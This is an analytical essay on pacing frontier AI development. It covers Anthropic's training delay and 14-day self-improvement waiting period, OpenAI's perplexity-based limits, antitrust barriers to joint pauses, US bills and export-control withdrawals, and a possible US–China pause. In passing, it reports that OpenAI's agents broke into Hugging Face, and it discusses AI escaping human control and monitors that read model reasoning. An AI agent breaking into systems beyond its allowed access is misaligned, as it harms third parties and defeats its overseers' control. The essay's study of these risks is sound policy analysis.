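OpenAI held back a finished product because of test results, even though it had close rivals. NASA, which had no such rivals, launched Challenger despite a comparable warning. But OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because the previous model was still on sale and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Shelving a release also does not necessarily slow research, as the case of Mythos showed.

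### Anthropic meets its own threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic did not stop development at that point, so a company that meets a capability threshold does not necessarily stop.

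When Anthropic's policy calls for delay, the company is to hold back development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. If the necessary safety work takes twelve months and the company is two months ahead, it could resume after two months with a sixth of the work done. The policy is therefore based on the assumption that a competitor can stop only for as long as its lead lasts.

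On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company had made the decision proactively and not because of any actual or suspected incident. Meeting the threshold may have influenced him, but he presented the delay as the company's own choice.

### Six weeks, and fourteen days at a time

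The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models for users). A hundred people working for six weeks do more than eleven person-years of work. If they stay beyond January, the transfer may improve safety more than the delay does.

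Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, not to all research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Work on better training methods can continue, so the run that starts in January may make up some of the lost time.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half of its lead. If it isn't ahead, the delay doesn't slow the frontier, and Anthropic falls further behind. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

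In September, Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. It would take nearly nine six-week delays, all matched by every rival, to gain one year, and about seventeen to gain two. Since Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, a six-week stop to all progress would forgo about as much capability as a three-month stop would have under the earlier trend, but it would still give safety researchers only six weeks.

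Anthropic also introduced a required waiting period before it may use a new model to help build the next one. The restriction applies to internal use of the model, not public release. The waiting period lasts 14 days, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

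At today's pace, a two-week wait before researchers can use a new model slows development very little. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 13 weeks, and the new model makes its researchers 50% more productive than the old one did. During the wait, they keep using the old model and do in two weeks what would have taken about nine days with the new one. Each wait therefore delays them by about five days in 13 weeks.

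The rule is designed for a much faster feedback loop than today's. If a company could go from one model to the next in two weeks, waiting two weeks each time would double the interval. However quickly its AI worked, the company could use at most 26 successive models a year to help build later ones. The rule would still allow a great deal of progress if each model were a large step beyond the last. Its effect also depends on what counts as a new model, because a company that updated an existing model in small steps might never have to wait.

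### Whether rivals followed

By early December, no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's. The most concrete steps of the autumn were these:

| Step | What stopped | What could continue | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September halt | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Products already on sale | Under a week after it became public |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Work on later versions | A later version came out in November |
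| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of one large training run | Other research and internal use | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to build its successor | Research with older models | 14 days for each model |

These steps disprove the strongest version of the premise, that competition prevents companies from stopping anything. They are consistent with a weaker version, that a company can't stop for longer than its lead, because all the stops in the table would fit within a lead of a few months. Anthropic would test the weaker version if it extended its delay into the spring while its rivals kept training.

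Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and market forces push the others to copy it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also sees a tension, because a leading company has more power to get others to adopt good practices, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

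The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the mechanism exists but doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile. He thinks that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that the safety standards at the "top" are still badly inadequate. He also suspects that recruits sometimes praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters in hiring.

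The mechanism probably works better for openness than for delay. A company that publishes a risk report or admits evaluators loses little if its rivals don't follow. If it delays training and they don't, it falls further behind every week, and recruits who want to work on the most capable models may prefer a company that is still training them. This fits what happened in the autumn. OpenAI published much internal data, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in its internal systems, but it didn't match Anthropic's six-week delay. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for this openness, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's example had any effect.

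In Gan's model, a slowdown by only one of three companies achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would, partly because its rivals eased off too. Outsiders can't tell whether anything similar happened at OpenAI, Google or xAI in December, because they can't see how much compute those companies are devoting to new models. If every company had embedded evaluators, they could find out.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

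OpenAI's main contribution to the debate was a way to define a limit that would bind everybody. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

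Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that came next, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for all n tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the models since GPT-6 less than 0.8. OpenAI's researchers saw a model begin to solve a series of hard mathematical problems, without special training for them, at a score of around 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, that model gave the right token a typical probability of about 47%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

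Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He left the first limit to an industry standard, so the proposal did not commit OpenAI to stopping at any particular point.

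*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out a flaw in this measure. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, the log probabilities of the tokens might total −100 for each. A model that splits the passage into 125 tokens would then score 0.80, while one that splits it into 160 would score 0.63 and seem to have passed the danger zone already. A limit that ignored this difference would therefore stop Anthropic before an equally capable OpenAI model. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but developers would also have to test their models on the same text.

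苏 adds that perplexity doesn't necessarily reflect what a model gains from later training or from reasoning at length before it answers. A developer that had reached the limit could still improve its model's capabilities in those ways. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover them, or a slowdown in pretraining would shift competition to the later stages.

On 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman set out their case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding. They said the limits could loosen as safeguards improved and people became more capable. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they wrote that they "would rather never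 build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

That is a stronger statement about willingness than the companies had usually made, but it leaves open who decides when control is at risk. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the present, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone. But if developers agree on a number and a milestone, outsiders will at least be able to tell when a company has broken its word.

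### What a delay costs

Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after going public in the largest offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, according to ABC News. It should have fallen if investors punish companies for going slowly.

One day's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. Investors may have taken the delay to mean that Anthropic was comfortably ahead, or that new rules would favour established companies. More importantly, the delay hardly affected the company's current income, because its existing models stayed on sale. A year without a new model would hurt the business much more if customers could get better ones elsewhere. Still, the rise suggests that fear of shareholders is a poor excuse for refusing a delay of a few weeks.

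A company can earn its rivals' trust by giving up something valuable. Anthropic gave up time to its rivals by delaying, and they will notice. But if its shareholders were pleased with the delay, it is a less convincing signal, because rivals may wonder whether Anthropic would accept a delay its shareholders disliked.

OpenAI faces a different kind of pressure. It has postponed its own public offering, so it still depends on private investors. In October, weeks after the company had halted training and shelved a model, Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI cannot give up ground to competitors. He evidently thought it could stop briefly without doing so. His remark is harder to reconcile with a long stop by OpenAI alone, and all his public proposals since then have been for limits that apply to everyone.

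### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Many critics think the companies call for a slowdown because it suits them. 苏 reports suspicions that OpenAI wants common limits to buy itself time. 苏 also reports complaints that the company is too secretive and a suggestion that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about fast progress as though someone else ran OpenAI. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to its own advantage.

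Whether a slowdown would freeze the market depends on what it limits. If two companies must stop at the same level of capability, the one that is six months ahead stops first, and the other catches up. If both must slow their rate of progress by the same amount, the follower stays just as far behind in capability. OpenAI has proposed limits on the level, while Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate. The accusation of freezing the market therefore fits Anthropic's plan better, and the accusation of buying time fits OpenAI's, at least if OpenAI is behind. Either kind of limit could also keep out new companies if proving that a model is safe became very expensive.

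Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times had less choice than it seems. OpenAI can cite its decision to publish perplexity figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

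A limit can be useful even if the company proposing it stands to gain. Self-interest is more of a concern in the details, because each company has reason to prefer a measure that stops its rivals first. That is a good reason to have someone other than the companies choose the measure and set the limit.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Putting him in charge of a single project would remove the competitive reasons for hurrying, but he still would not want a complete pause on the evidence he has now.

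## How one government can slow several companies at once

A government can stop several companies on the same day without merging them. It can order them all to stop, or it can let them agree to stop together. Either would address the companies' usual reason for not stopping alone, that their rivals would carry on. Both are difficult under American law as of late 2026, because competition law discourages such an agreement and Congress has not passed a law specifically for ordering companies to stop.

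### An early design

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how a joint stop might operate in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their trigger is a failed test. Developers already tested new models for dangerous capabilities, but a bad result at one company didn't oblige the others to do anything. The scheme has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
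3. The other developers hear of the result and pause related work too.
4. Researchers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

A developer loses less by finding a danger when the others have to stop too. Suppose company A's model fails a test six months before company B's would have. If each company had to stop only when its own model failed, A would stop and B would have six months to catch up. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, B stops as well, so A is still six months ahead when both resume.

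B may not like this. It has to stop although its own model has passed, and it may suspect A of failing on purpose to protect its lead. There is also an opposite temptation, because a company that runs its own tests can choose easy ones. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which deal with these problems to different degrees:

| Version | Who tests the models | Why developers stop |
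|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers, or testers they choose | Public pressure |
| Collective agreement | Developers, or testers they choose | They have promised one another |
| Shared auditor | One auditor for several developers | They have agreed to pause if any model fails |
| Legal duty | Developers, because the law requires it | The law requires it |

A shared auditor makes it harder for companies to pick easy tests or fake a failure. Alaga and Schuett conclude that coordinated pausing is promising but must overcome practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law. The antitrust risk is greatest for the collective agreement and the shared auditor, since both depend on a promise between competitors.

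### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. If AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, their customers get less for their money than they would if the companies competed.

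Safety is a weaker defence for a pacing agreement than one might expect. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful. The main argument for pacing is that competition makes AI dangerous, and the court has already refused to accept that reasoning from another industry.

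On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) and Google, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

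The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies control its safety. He wants someone other than those companies to decide, which is roughly what the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for.

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Companies don't break this part of the law by independently deciding to do the same thing, or because their executives hold the same opinion. So far, the companies have not slowed down together. Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its training run in November. A joint pause would require all four to stop on the same date for the same period, which would make the suit much stronger.

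The damages might be bearable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 million people pay $20 a month and a court finds that the slowdown made a year's subscription worth 10% less. Each has lost $24, or $480 million in all. Antitrust law triples that to $1.44 billion, about a thousandth of the valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in October. A company that believed a pause would prevent a catastrophe could afford to risk those damages, though its lawyers would also have to consider court orders against the agreement and, in the worst case, criminal charges.

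### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei anticipated the problem. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

A waiver for conversations wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging," accusing the companies of using safety to keep competitors out.

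Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was just as suspicious, saying "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate outside antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also want a way to structure AI safety talks until Washington shows more leadership.

Antitrust experts mostly think existing law is adequate for safety cooperation between AI companies. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked a politically mixed group of them whether such cooperation needs special protection, and published their anonymous answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another thought a standard-setting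 organisation could handle the safety concerns within current law. A third thought the companies had already shown that they lack the right incentives, and preferred regulation.

The most common view was that the companies need no antitrust exemption but would benefit from guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One expert stressed that the reply would have to be prompt. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting regulators trade competition for safety. That expert still favoured guidance, because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute.

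Guidance is probably enough for sharing test methods or incident reports, but it has a serious gap for an actual pause. A business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do. It doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the September suit.

Congress has protected cooperation between companies from antitrust suits before, in narrow cases. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar agreement for AI would have an official attend the companies' discussions, which might ease some of the suspicion that they are shielding themselves from competitors, but it would need an administration that wanted them to slow down.

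Neither dispute is near a settlement. The suit was less than three months old in early December, and class actions of this kind usually take years. The administration's October reply was a clear rebuff, and in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing whether an exemption would be a good idea.

None of this favours a merger. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the leading developers would end competition between them. It would also affect prices and products permanently, whereas a pause restrains one kind of competition for a limited time. If the merger went through, the antitrust problem with pausing would disappear, because a company can't conspire with itself. But the companies would first need permission for something much larger than a pause. Congress could create a national project by statute and override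 competition law, but a Congress willing to do that could more easily permit or order a joint pause.

### Laws that would apply to every company

A government order to stop avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that each obey the same law are not making an agreement with one another. The companies may also lobby for such a law together, and the plaintiffs in the September suit say they don't object to that.

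Several candidate arrangements emerged in the summer and autumn of 2026, and they differ most in who can call a stop. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it doesn't create binding rules.

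A board that receives an alarming audit can halt a project, but it already had that power before the accord, and it still has to worry about competitors. The accord might matter more later, because the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those duties would help a government find out that a model is dangerous, but none would require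 a developer to stop.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of her revised bill and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. Progress in the House has been slow. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

Another House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Its sponsors unveiled it in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Such an emergency power is quick, but it works best when the danger is already visible. Without a source of information inside the companies, officials will learn of the danger only after it has harmed people.

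A government can require testing without having the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which the Commerce Department's AI testing centre must evaluate each model before release. The centre can't block the release, and if it misses a deadline, the developer may go ahead. If the centre were too understaffed to meet its deadlines, developers could therefore release models without an evaluation. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors.

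### Amodei's five principles

The most detailed plan from inside the industry is the federal law outlined in Amodei's November essay. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, not only before releasing it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check the models.

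The government could then block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. Lifland still prefers that officials make these judgements, because companies would be weighing the public's risk against their own profit.

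The speed limit needs less judgement, because nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. For an initial 60 to 90 days after a company has a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve the next ones. That wait would limit each company to at most four to six such generations a year, and it would be equally long for every company.

Lifland's group estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The group calls the assumption about small improvements generous and the estimates very uncertain. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

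Two months is a short delay for a rule that sounds so strict, but researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. If every company had to wait two years, AI could hardly speed up its own development, though people and older models would continue the work. The law would then let an official impose something close to a pause by lengthening the wait.

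Lifland would rather limit the compute each company may use for AI research. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Lifland objects that somebody must then decide what counts as a match. Companies can get around a compute limit by labeling research as something else, but inspectors can at least count chips and read usage logs.

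The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who can trigger a stop | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company itself | Internal staff, auditors and the board | Nobody outside the company |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nobody, under the duties described above | Independent auditors | A civilian federal authority |
| House "kill switch" bill | The federal government | Depends on other laws | The federal government |
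| Amodei's outline | The government, or the waiting period automatically | Official or licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government |

This table does not include Alaga and Schuett's rule that all developers stop when one model fails. An order that blocks a single dangerous model leaves rivals free to continue, and they may be a month from building the same thing. A law meant to replace consolidation would have to make one company's bad result grounds for stopping all of them.

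### State law and an outright ban

A state could also hold the power to order a stop. California is the obvious candidate because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. A Californian proposal for emergency shutdowns raises the same questions as the federal bills about who declares the emergency and who supplies the evidence. Companies would probably also challenge the state's authority to halt work outside its borders, since they train models in data centres in Texas, Tennessee and elsewhere.

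Federal law might settle that question by taking the power away from states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to be stricter. Mowshowitz agrees, and also agrees that companies should remain liable for harm they negligently cause, even if they complied with the rules. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a court can award damages only after the harm, so liability can't replace the power to stop a company beforehand.

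Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban. Congress would make the decision in advance, so no official would have to recognise the critical moment or resist a company's arguments that it hasn't arrived. The government would still need people to look for violations and courts to punish them. Unless the ban sets conditions for its own end, lifting it would take another act of Congress, which makes it harder to abandon under pressure but also harder to adjust to good news. The ban would have to pass a Congress in which milder bills have been waiting for a vote.

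The president is an obstacle to all of these. Huamani reports that Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and said that strongly implemented regulation would bankrupt the companies. Even if a law allows the government to stop every developer, the companies will keep going if the official who decides thinks stopping is foolish. A single project under the same official would also keep going.

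### What embedded evaluators add

A rule about internal use is hard to enforce from outside, because customers can see which models a company sells but not which ones its researchers use. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could find out by checking usage records and asking staff. Amodei's outline would require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, who would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate and verify that they work as described.

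Evaluators can't stop a company's AI development themselves. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. AI evaluators who come at a company's invitation are in a weaker position, since the company can withdraw the invitation or limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. To support enforcement, evaluators would need to send a regulator their findings, unedited by the company, and the company must not be able to dismiss them for doing so.

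The regulator also needs some independence. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in theory an independent division. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House wants American companies to stay ahead, it might prefer not to hear that a model should be delayed. It might also listen to reports of one company's problems and ignore reports of another's.

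Trahan wants oversight handled by a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than by the national security apparatus. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller developers' complaints that the government's secret rules could give some companies a head start. Rivals have to believe that a stop applies to everyone, which they can't do if they aren't allowed to read the rules.

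### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

The American government has already used export controls, which are laws about what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026, and the models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these events.

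An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said explicitly that it did not create a licence requirement. The administration finalised the framework in August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But a company that has seen the government remove a competitor's best products is likely to treat a request as an order, which is why Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

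The June withdrawal is good evidence that a state can stop a frontier developer's release without owning the company or merging the industry. The government needed no new statute and no consent from the other companies. The withdrawal also lends some support to the AI Futures Project's view that the US government could already make companies pace development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time".

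That claim goes beyond the evidence, because pacing development means limiting research. An order to withdraw a model stops customers from using it, but the developer's staff can still use it for research, as Anthropic's did with Mythos. The order can even help that research for a while, because it frees the chips that were serving customers. The lost income hurts in the longer run, but 19 days is too short for that to matter much to a company that investors are eager to fund.

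The two kinds of order also deal with different dangers. Withdrawing a model protects the public from misuse but does little about loss of control, which can begin inside the company. An order that only blocks releases might give a false sense of safety, because the public would see no new models while companies kept improving their internal ones.

Export law could restrict some of that internal work, because giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as an export, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens. But the restrictions would depend on researchers' nationality rather than the danger of their work, and the Americans on the team could continue.

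Anyone with an account can tell within minutes whether a company has obeyed an order to withdraw a model. An order to stop research would have to specify which training runs and internal uses it covered. It would have to apply to every frontier developer at once, and someone inside each company would need to check compliance for as long as it lasted.

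## How the United States and China could pause together

Neither a merger of the American developers nor an order from Washington would bind developers in China, so the lead over China would still limit how long the United States could stop. The stop would probably be shorter than the lead. A project that is seven months ahead and wants to restart while still two months ahead can stop for five months. A much longer stop would require China to stop too.

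### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch measures the gap as the time between an American model reaching a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a Chinese model matching it. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

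The two figures are close, but both could be off. Comparisons of public models miss the ones that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the American lead may be longer than it looks. Test scores can also make a follower seem closer than it is if it trains its models to do well on familiar tests. But Chinese developers may be holding back models too, which would make the lead shorter than it looks.

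Measures of compute and data centres give a different picture. In a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic emphasised that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. He warns that the counts depend on the definition of a data centre, and they don't measure how many AI chips are inside.

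As in Gan's model, the time China would need to catch up may differ from Epoch's seven-month gap. If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, the last seven months produced as much progress as fourteen months used to. A Chinese developer still moving at the old pace would need fourteen months to catch up. One that had also doubled its pace would need seven, and one that stole the model would need hardly any time. China's shortage of compute makes the longer figure more plausible, unless its developers learn mostly by copying.

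The essay *America First* offers hope that coordination among American companies might be enough to slow both countries. If Chinese models owe much of their progress to publicly available American models, slower American releases would slow China as well. The essay presents this as speculation and suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on public American models. Nobody seems to have a good measurement yet. The argument also relies on internal progress continuing faster than public releases, so the approach would not help if the danger is in the internal work.

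### Whether the lead limits how long democracies can slow down

In his September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he expects those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if the Chinese projects avoided a disaster, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

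Sacks fears that regulation would use up the US lead. But in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wants product liability, not official approval, to discipline the companies. His fear about the lead is hard to reconcile with what he told them, because a voluntary stop by the leading companies would use up the lead just as fast as a compulsory one. His argument is also about the United States slowing alone, so it has little force against a stop that China joins.

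President Trump was blunter when asked about the companies' appeal two days later. He said that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that nobody says what the race is for. Different countries can lead in frontier models, cyber defence, robotics or the number of factories that use AI. A Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure, and that American systems couldn't detect or counter, would be a serious danger, but a Chinese model that scored slightly higher on a general test might not be. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained engineers, however good their software is.

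If Bauschard is right, Amodei's limit is less strict than it sounds. The United States could pause for slightly longer than its lead and fall a few weeks behind for a while without losing anything decisive. That is harder to believe near automated AI research, when a few weeks' advantage might grow instead of fading. Bauschard responds that Amodei warns such systems could escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that they will obey whichever state owns them. If they wouldn't obey, a lead by either country is dangerous, and getting China to stop is worth more than staying ahead of it.

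### What would trigger the stop, and what would stop

The most detailed plan for a joint stop is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². The upper limit is less than a tenth of the usual estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the ban would stop frontier training as soon as it took effect.

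A compute limit is easy to define, because

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

A capability threshold tracks danger better than a compute limit does, but it would work less well as a treaty rule because each side would have to trust the other's tests. An agreement could use both. Either government could call a pause when any developer in either country met an agreed capability test, and the compute limit would then determine which training runs had to stop. The limit would need to fall as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, then two years from now a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁴ does today.

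The two governments would also disagree about where to stop. As with the companies' proposals, stopping at a common level of capability would let whoever is behind catch up. China will presumably prefer that, while the United States will want both to stop on the same day. A compromise might let China continue up to an agreed point below the American level, or give it access to some American models in exchange for stopping early.

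### Counting chips and data centres

Each side would first declare its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would compare the declarations with the records of the factories that made the chips, then visit the sites to count them. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues that sales records would reveal large projects, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to keep chips from states that refuse to cooperate. This argument was stronger when China made few AI chips of its own. Inspectors would now also need access to Chinese chip factories, and even honest records would omit smuggled chips.

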